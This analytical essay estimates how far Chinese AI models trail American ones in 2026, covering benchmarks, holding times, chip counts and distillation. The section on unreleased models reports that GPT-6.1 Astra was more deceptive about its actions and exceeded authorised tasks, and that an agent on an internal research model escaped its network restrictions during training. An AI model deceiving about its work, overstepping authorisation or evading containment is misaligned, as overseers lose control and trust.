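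Changing the tests can change the measured gap even when the models stay the same. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had ranked fourth on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The earlier near-tie therefore depended on the earlier tests, though the gap didn't necessarily quadruple, because a point on one version isn't equivalent to a point on the other.

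The individual results vary even more. K3.1 Pro had the world's highest score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research on the command line, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Depending on which test they cite, someone could argue that China leads or that it is far behind.

A percentage gap does not show which tests produced it. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. If these figures were put on one chart, the American lead would appear to triple in the spring and then shrink by a third in a month.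 The Stanford figure is also hard to reconcile with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The CAISI estimate remains the better guide for policy.

Tests can also become outdated. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, gives GPT-4o 95.5 and DeepSeek V3 94.1 on a measure that suited the models of 2024. By the time DeepSeek released V3 that December, OpenAI had already released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and developers had begun competing on different skills. A fixed set of benchmarks tends to show the follower catching up, because both sides eventually score close to the maximum.

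### Training on test material

Even if no test questions leak, a model can score well on a benchmark because its developer trained it on many similar tasks. This practice, known as benchmaxxing, improves the benchmark score more than the model's performance on other tasks.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that K3 had "some brittleness" that made him suspect this practice. He works for a direct competitor and offered no measurements, so his remark is little more than a reason to test further. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes the practice as standard across the industry and says many companies buy training data for benchmarks on which they trail. If American laboratories do it too, it inflates scores on both sides and distorts the gap only to the extent that one side does it more.

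Evaluators usually keep tests private so that models can't train on the questions. When Artificial Analysis moved 60% of its new index to tests with private questions or answers, Chinese models fell further behind. They may have trained on the old questions, but the new tests are also harder and cover different work, which could also explain the wider gap. When the company revised its knowledge benchmark, removing public questions among other changes, scores fell by only 2 points on average, which suggests that leaked questions had little effect on that benchmark.

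K3's results on private tests are also evidence against simple cheating. AA-Briefcase asks models to produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar work from thousands of files. Artificial Analysis has never published these files, so K3 could not have memorised the tasks. K3 came second in the world with a rating of 1543, behind Fable 5 on 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 1501, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot could still have trained K3 heavily on similar office work, but customers who want that work done have little reason to object.

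### Scores that developers report themselves

Developers tend to report higher scores for their models than independent testers do. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of results, one from the developer and one from an independent tester, for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies (p = 0.29).

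These figures are provisional because they come from a project web page that gives little detail on how SPAR matched the pairs. A sample of this size could also miss a modest difference, so the lack of a significant one does not prove that the two countries overstate equally. The result still counts against the assumption that Chinese companies are uniquely unreliable.

An error of 5 percentage points is large compared with the gap itself, which SPAR estimated at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method. On CAISI's scale, raising a score from 50% to 55% adds about 35 points of ability, roughly a month of American progress at the pace of late 2025. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 130 points, or almost four months. Small exaggerations therefore distort the comparison most on easy benchmarks, where both sides already score highly.

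Comparing one company's claims with another's would cancel much of the error if both exaggerated by the same amount. But Moonshot's launch table mixed the company's own results for K3 with scores from rivals' announcements and public leaderboards. The models also often ran in different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and information), and K3 used Moonshot's own harness on several coding tests.

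Some of these choices favoured K3's rivals. On one benchmark, Moonshot gave the other models their best score from any harness. Other choices probably hurt them. On a test of long programming jobs, Fable 5 hit fallbacks, in which the service does not give its normal response, on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot said this may have lowered the model's score. On an in-house test, 10% of the tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards. To its credit, Moonshot disclosed all this in footnotes, but news stories about a launch rarely include these details.

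### Getting a model's best performance

Elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, can affect scores more than the differences between models do. Most frontier models now have effort settings that control how long they reason before answering. On the same version of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 46. A tester who ran Opus 5.5 at its lowest setting would have found the Chinese model 11 points ahead.

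Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort throughout, and thezvi suspected that K3 used many more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, than Fable or Sol did in similar tests. Part of K3's apparent ability may therefore have come from extra computing time. That is fair when judging what a model can do at its best, but less fair when judging which side has the more efficient model.

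Poor elicitation can also make a Chinese model look worse than it is. Moonshot warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the harness fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. An outside tester who used a standard harness and missed this could get a low score and blame the model. The developer knows its model's quirks best but has more reason to flatter it, so when an independent score is lower than the developer's, some of the difference is exaggeration and some is the outsider's lack of skill with that model. SPAR's 5-point difference probably reflects both.

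### Size and running cost

A benchmark score does not show how large a model is or what it costs to run. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. American companies rarely publish parameter counts, but scaling01 inferred from remarks by the chief executive of Cursor, a coding company, that Opus 4.8 probably has about 1.5 trillion. If that guess is right, Moonshot needed a much larger model to match Opus 4.8, and the American model would be more efficient even if their scores were equal.

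Cost matters in a national comparison because it determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of 64 or more AI chips, so most people cannot run it themselves even though its weights are public. In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, calculated that the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 index points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

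Price comparisons favor Chinese models on some tests and American models on others. On the full Artificial Analysis index in July, K3 cost $0.95 per task, compared with $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. On AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took almost an hour per task. UK AISI estimated that a full run at its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, both Chinese, compared with about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. These are mostly list prices, which a company can set below its costs to win customers. Still, they suggest that leaving out cost hides an American advantage in some comparisons and a Chinese one in others.

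### The public gap in late 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60, Claude Opus 5.5 had 59 and GPT-6 Astra had 57, according to Heute's *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 in late November. Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro had each moved by only one point since version 5 came out in October, and most of the change was at the top, where the new leader was American.

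PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had "narrowed again" when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, and cited the model's win over GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. The release did narrow the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model. When version 5 launched, the best model with downloadable weights scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, was 12 points behind. Publishing its weights therefore cut the open-weight gap by more than half, but did not make any Chinese laboratory more capable.

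The most direct recent estimate in months comes from Epoch. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This result covers only hacking, although Tom's Hardware described it as a gap in intelligence. It also doesn't show that the gap has grown since UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months, because the two organisations used different tests.

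Two estimates of the gap in general ability were close. By early December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated that the best Chinese models matched American models from six and a half months earlier across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put the gap at six to seven months. The two may draw on overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a shorter gap of 4.4 months for open-weight models, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

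The best single estimate of the public backward-looking gap at the end of 2026 is six to seven months. Fable 5.2 did not change this estimate, but it raised the level that Chinese developers still have to reach.

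## What do public releases leave out?

The estimated gap of six to seven months between American and Chinese models is based on release dates, but developers have their models for some time before releasing them. If developers in both countries hold their models equally long, release dates still give the right gap. If American developers hold theirs longer, the gap between the best models each side has internally is longer than the public one.

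### Why developers hold models back

Testing causes much of the delay. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of safety testing and further work before a possible release. According to Claude Mythos Preview's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of the model might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely. Later tests found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, so Anthropic gave it only to partners that maintain important software. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction, so an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy.

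Large models are also expensive to run for the public. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected developers to keep their biggest models in-house because of this cost and because rivals could distil them. The researcher expected developers to sell cheaper models distilled from the big ones instead. scaling01 suspects that Anthropic made Fable 5 from Mythos Preview in this way.

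A developer may want to keep a model for its own research. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with sole access to a model that speeds up research has a strong incentive to guard it. Half of the 20 researchers who addressed the question in the interviews expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. But Anthropic also concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not compressed two years of research progress into one, so the research advantage may be smaller than the productivity figure suggests.

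Governments can delay or reverse a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 Sol after consulting the US government, and that the government had restricted Fable and Mythos for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

### Models that existed before the public could use them

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | First access for outside users | Known holding time |
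|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, partners only | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | at least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the planned October release | open-ended |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | no release date as of 6 October 2026 | open-ended |

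The GPT-4 date comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It marks when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model. OpenAI itself reported six months of safety work.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public. The nearest public equivalent was Fable 5, released on 9 June, which has an Epoch score of 160, compared with scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview. The partners waited six weeks for what Anthropic's staff had in February, and everyone else waited about fifteen weeks for a comparable model. The actual waits may have been slightly shorter, because the staff began with an early version that may have been weaker than the one announced in April.

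OpenAI was already evaluating Astra when it told Axios on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Selected organisations got Astra first, and only a small group of testers got its advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32%, but Astra's published results reflect special access, so an ordinary customer could not have reproduced that score with the standard version.

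GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's internal tests because of its behaviour rather than a lack of ability. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves open whether its staff could keep using this one. Outsiders judging OpenAI by its releases would have seen no progress that month.

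OpenAI has published results from its mathematics model but not the model itself. In September it said that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Anyone can therefore confirm those proofs without the model, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem.

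Outsiders can't confirm how the model found the proofs. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for individual problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until others could replicate the results with the model. The proofs are good evidence that OpenAI had a system able to produce them, but weaker evidence of how much help and computing it needed. OpenAI was working to release the model but gave no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

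Outsiders learned of other unreleased models only because something went wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that an unnamed OpenAI model had played a key role in the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI had since deactivated the model. On 20 September an agent running on an internal research model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. That model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It could have been the mathematics model.

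scaling01 argued in July that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models. The analyst presumed that GPT-6 had already finished training. OpenAI's later account counts against that detail, since the company paused some of Astra's training after the July attack. The broader argument is plausible, but its size depends on how long each side holds its models.

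### Correcting the public gap

Take a level of ability that both sides have reached. Each side had it internally on its release date minus its holding time. The internal gap is the difference between those two internal dates:

internal gap = (follower's release date − follower's holding time) − (leader's release date − leader's holding time)

The difference between the two release dates is the public gap, so:

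internal gap = public gap + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose the leader releases a model on 1 January after holding it for six weeks, and the follower releases an equally good one on 1 July after holding it for two. The public gap is six months, but the leader had its model on 20 November and the follower on 17 June, so the internal gap is about seven months. With the same holding times, the late-2026 estimate of six to seven months would become an internal gap of about seven to eight.

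The two weeks is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With a public gap of six months, the internal gap in months would be:

| Follower's holding time | Leader holds for 6 weeks | Leader holds for 15 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 2 weeks | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| 6 weeks | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| 3 months | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Each extra month that Chinese developers keep a model private before release shortens the internal gap by a month. If American developers hold a model for six weeks, Chinese developers would need to have held theirs for more than seven months to be level. A few weeks' uncertainty about how long Chinese testing takes therefore changes the estimated gap only slightly.

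An analyst who adds the holding time to the public gap must end the holding time at the release where the public gap begins. For Mythos Preview, that could be the partners-only release in April, with a holding time of six weeks, or Fable 5's general release in June, with a holding time of fifteen weeks. Counting the public gap from April and adding fifteen weeks would count the period from April to June twice.

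The leader's holding time in the formula also refers to the older model that the follower has now matched. GPT-6.1 Astra therefore did not affect the backward-looking gap, but it increased the distance Chinese developers had to cover by an amount outsiders could not measure.

Even the American half of the formula rests on little data. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that staff also appear to have had Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before the public did, but an analyst would need the dates too. scaling01 knew that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February but used its April launch date because the other models' internal release dates were unknown. The US government may not know those dates either. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently determine which internal models exist or what they can do.

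### Chinese holding times and secret models

The evidence that Chinese developers hold their models only briefly before release is indirect. Chinese developers have released many of their most capable systems, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Lin Junyang has described Alibaba as using most of its compute to serve customers, and a company that does this has less left for a large model it does not sell. scaling01 thinks that American laboratories test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones and that this could add about a month to the gap. That is close to the four-week difference in the example above, but it is one analyst's judgement.

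Chinese developers do hold models for some time before releasing them, though. Moonshot's engineers used an early version of K3 for their own work before its launch, and the company must also have been developing K3.1 Pro before releasing it that autumn. In the summer of 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, predicted that China would have a "Fable-class" model before the first quarter of 2027, which suggests that he did not already know of one. However, he may not know what his competitors have, and he would be unlikely to disclose a secret state project.

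The more likely a secret AI project would be to leave a public trace, the more the lack of one suggests that no such project exists. In a hypothetical case, suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that China has a secret frontier model at 10%, then finds no public trace of one. If such a project would leave a trace 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would leave a trace only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

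OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 AI chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A secret Chinese project of that size would be hard to hide completely because it would need so many chips, so much power and so many staff. A security agency that retrained an open-weight model such as K3 for hacking would need far fewer chips and might leave no public trace. A lack of public signs is therefore fairly good evidence against a secret Chinese equivalent of Astra, but almost no evidence against a specialised hacking model.

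### Reasons to reveal or conceal

A release brings in customers, and an impressive one can attract investors and staff. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* also mentioned commercial pressure, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Chinese companies have an extra reason to publish weights, because open models have won them users in regions that want an alternative to American platforms.

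A developer can try to get credit for a model by announcing its results without releasing it, which gives competitors much less to distil than a public release would. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it had no plans to release the model in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The mathematics papers of 2026 followed the same approach on a larger scale.

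A competitor that sees a large lead might give up, or it might spend more. Charnock and colleagues think competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research if a company disclosed that it had moved much of its compute to internal use. They also note that disclosure could reveal a new training run long before release. A company that doesn't want to provoke a race has some reason to keep quiet, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

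Government controls give companies in both countries a reason to understate their capabilities. American companies learned in June that strong hacking ability could bring restrictions from their own government. A Chinese company that seems to have caught up strengthens the argument in Washington for tighter chip controls. Tang and Lin may have been right when they said that China was behind, since tests of public models support this. But a developer hiding a stronger model could have said the same thing, so their remarks are weak evidence about secret models.

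### What published weights prove

A developer can announce a score without letting anyone repeat the test. Even an honest score may come from a version that the public never gets. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

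The developer of a closed model also controls what outsiders can test. The public version can look weaker than the underlying model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists biology as well as cybersecurity among the restricted areas.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these problems. Testers can check the developer's claims on their own machines, and can retrain the model not to refuse requests to see what it is able to do. The developer cannot secretly substitute a stronger model during a test or remove an ability afterwards.

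Like any release, though, the weights give only a lower bound on the developer's capabilities. Better elicitation may later show that the model was more capable than anyone had measured, and analysts cannot tell from the weights whether the model is a cheaper version of a stronger one that the developer did not release.

Chinese developers could also stop releasing their best models openly. According to a Reuters report cited by Axios, Chinese authorities met leading technology companies in the summer of 2026 to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If Beijing did so, American analysts would lose their best evidence about China's progress. The gap measured from public releases would then grow, even if Chinese developers were catching up.

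## What do chips, training costs and copying reveal?

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, American analysts would have to learn more from the chips, electricity, money and training data that go into a model. To estimate ability, an analyst counts the chips a developer can use and works out how much computing the developer could put into one training run. The analyst then allows for how well the developer's methods turn computing into ability, and predicts a range of ability. This method is partly reliable because nobody can build a frontier model without a lot of chips. But the errors multiply from step to step, and a developer can also copy some abilities from a rival's model.

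### Counting the chips

Money and electricity are the easiest inputs to see. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Electricity capacity can be used to check claims about where chips are. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, and all of Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred. Either one little-known company was using a large share of the country's capacity, or many of the servers went somewhere else.

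Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used trade and procurement records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and middlemen in Southeast Asia. She identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could goods being resold or relabeled on the way.

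Juniewicz also estimated for Epoch AI that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

Her estimate leaves out rented chips. A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and until November 2026 this was generally legal as long as the chips' owner was not Chinese. Smuggling and renting can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Alibaba and others, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented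 chips, which a count of legal imports and Chinese-made chips would miss, make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Published weights can show which chips a developer had access to. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends on how many processing units the chip has. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 units and its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Traces of the starting numbers survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* used these traces to identify the chips, and was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

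Six Chinese models released since April 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, matched Blackwell. This is good evidence that their developers had access to restricted chips. It doesn't show where the chips were, how the developers got them, or whether they used the same chips for the rest of the training. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent still matched Hopper.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how much of a developer's compute goes to serving customers. According to Lin Junyang, serving customers took up most of Alibaba's compute.

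### From chips to training compute

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token of training text. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, since many large models use only part of themselves at a time. So:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good worked example because DeepSeek disclosed so much about it. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The H800 chips DeepSeek used can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a standard number format. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Unemployment Labs assumes they run at 35% of full speed. At that rate, the training would take about 2.6 million chip-hours, or 53 days on 2,048 chips.

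DeepSeek said it used 2,048 chips. Unemployment Labs' version of the calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500, so the method works well when the inputs are known.

For Kimi K3, the same method gives 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips running for two to three months, with a wider range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the researchers said they were not confident in these counts, which depend on assumptions that no one can confirm from the model's weights.

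An eightfold range is about what one should expect. Suppose an analyst has to guess the active parameters, tokens, utilisation and length of the run, and each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If all four errors push the result in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical error is a factor of about 2.25 either way, which still makes the top of the range about five times the bottom.

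### From compute to a lag in months

The next step needs an allowance for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Analysts often combine the two into effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency. If the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's grows by a factor of g each year, the leader was at the follower's present level when its own effective compute was R times smaller. In months, the lead is:

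lead = 12 × log(R) / log(g)

Heffernan relays an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months. In this formula, those two figures imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a much smaller American advantage of five times. The predicted lead, in months, depends heavily on both numbers:

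| Yearly growth in effective compute | Fivefold US advantage | Sixteenfold US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 | 21 |
| 13 times | 7.5 | 13 |
| 25 times | 6 | 10 |

The measured gap between American and Chinese models is six to seven months. If the United States has a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, Chinese developers seem to be doing far better than their chips allow, and something else must be helping them. But the difference in computing power explains almost all of the gap if the advantage is only fivefold and computing power is growing fast.

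At 13-fold annual growth, each doubling of the ratio of American to Chinese compute adds about three months to the predicted American lead. An analyst who missed half of China's compute because the chips were hidden would therefore overestimate the lead by about three months.

It is also unclear whose compute to compare. AI Futures Project, which expected a gap of only three to six months, pointed out that both countries' chips are spread over many companies and uses. The ratio for a single training run could be quite different from the national ratio. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, about 40 times the best estimate for K3, although the two runs may have differed in chip type and length.

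According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress credits distillation with closing roughly half of the 13-month lead. In the formula, halving the lead means cutting the effective ratio from 16 to 4, so distillation would have to be equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. But a lead shorter than predicted could have other causes. Epoch AI describes several other ways for knowledge to reach laboratories with less compute. Researchers gossip, change jobs, and can reconstruct a rival's methods from public information. Knowing that something is possible can also persuade a laboratory to work on it. Better Chinese algorithms would shrink the gap as well.

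### DeepSeek's $6 million model

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 seemed to show that a model's ability no longer depended on compute. R1 rivalled the best American models, and DeepSeek appeared to have trained it for about $6 million when American companies were spending tens of millions. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours.

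The $6 million came from the technical report on V3, the model that DeepSeek developed into R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

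Buying a training cluster costs far more than renting one. Unemployment Labs estimated that a cluster big enough to train K3 would cost $150 million to $200 million to buy, and a developer needs to own or have access to one that size before it can start training.

So investors were comparing the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies. The saving was still real, since the final run was cheap even compared with other final runs.

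Some argue that known trends could have predicted DeepSeek's performance, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, which makes it cheaper over time to match an earlier model. Suppose an American company spent $30 million on a training run, and better methods cut the cost of matching the result to a quarter each year. A year later, a competitor would need $7.5 million. On this view, R1 was roughly on the trend, and compute still mattered as much as before.

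The argument is persuasive about the price, but it does much less to explain who would reach that price first. To predict that it would be DeepSeek, an analyst also had to know that the company had a couple of thousand suitable chips and engineers who could use them well. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Yet the V3 report, which gave the chip count and the cost, had been public for about a month when the markets fell.

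### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer writes many prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as fixing software bugs. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, including the step-by-step reasoning if it can get it. It then removes the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like those that remain.

Developers can also use the stronger model to grade their own model's repeated attempts at a problem, then train their model to make the successful approaches more likely. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that developers can use a stronger model to clean their training data. None of this requires access to the stronger model's weights.

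Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some sell tools for doing it. The dispute is about developers who use false accounts, or get around other restrictions, to distil a competitor's model.

Distillation makes a model weaker evidence of its developer's own abilities. Kimi K3's weights prove that Moonshot has a model with K3's abilities. Where those abilities came from matters a great deal for forecasting Moonshot's next model, though not for defending a network against K3. A developer that relies on copying can follow the leader closely but will struggle to overtake it, because it needs the leader to go first. It will also fall further behind if the leader keeps its best models private or gets better at blocking the copying.

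The same problem affects estimates of compute. Copying reduces the computing a developer needs to find good answers itself, so an analyst who estimates the developer's chip supply from its model's ability will tend to overestimate it.

### The evidence for copying

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to CNAS. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

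Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" one of R1's training sets, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's estimate is 8 to 21 times that size, or about one order of magnitude larger.

By September, Anthropic had attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Korea Times called the joint accusation by the FBI, the NSA and CISA on 8 September the US government's most comprehensive report on the subject so far. It quoted Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who said the agencies were alleging unauthorised access, which goes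 beyond ordinary distillation, and that the allegations were still contested.

Around the same time, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude. If they did, anyone testing those companies' online services may sometimes have been testing Claude.

Beijing called the American accusations unfounded, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot also distilled Claude.

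Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. He also says that most laboratories distil each other's models. His figures show that China has plenty of talent, but they don't show how its companies trained particular models.

Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, but outsiders cannot check its account, and the company wants tighter controls on China. The best independent support comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Together, these sources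 are strong evidence that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale.

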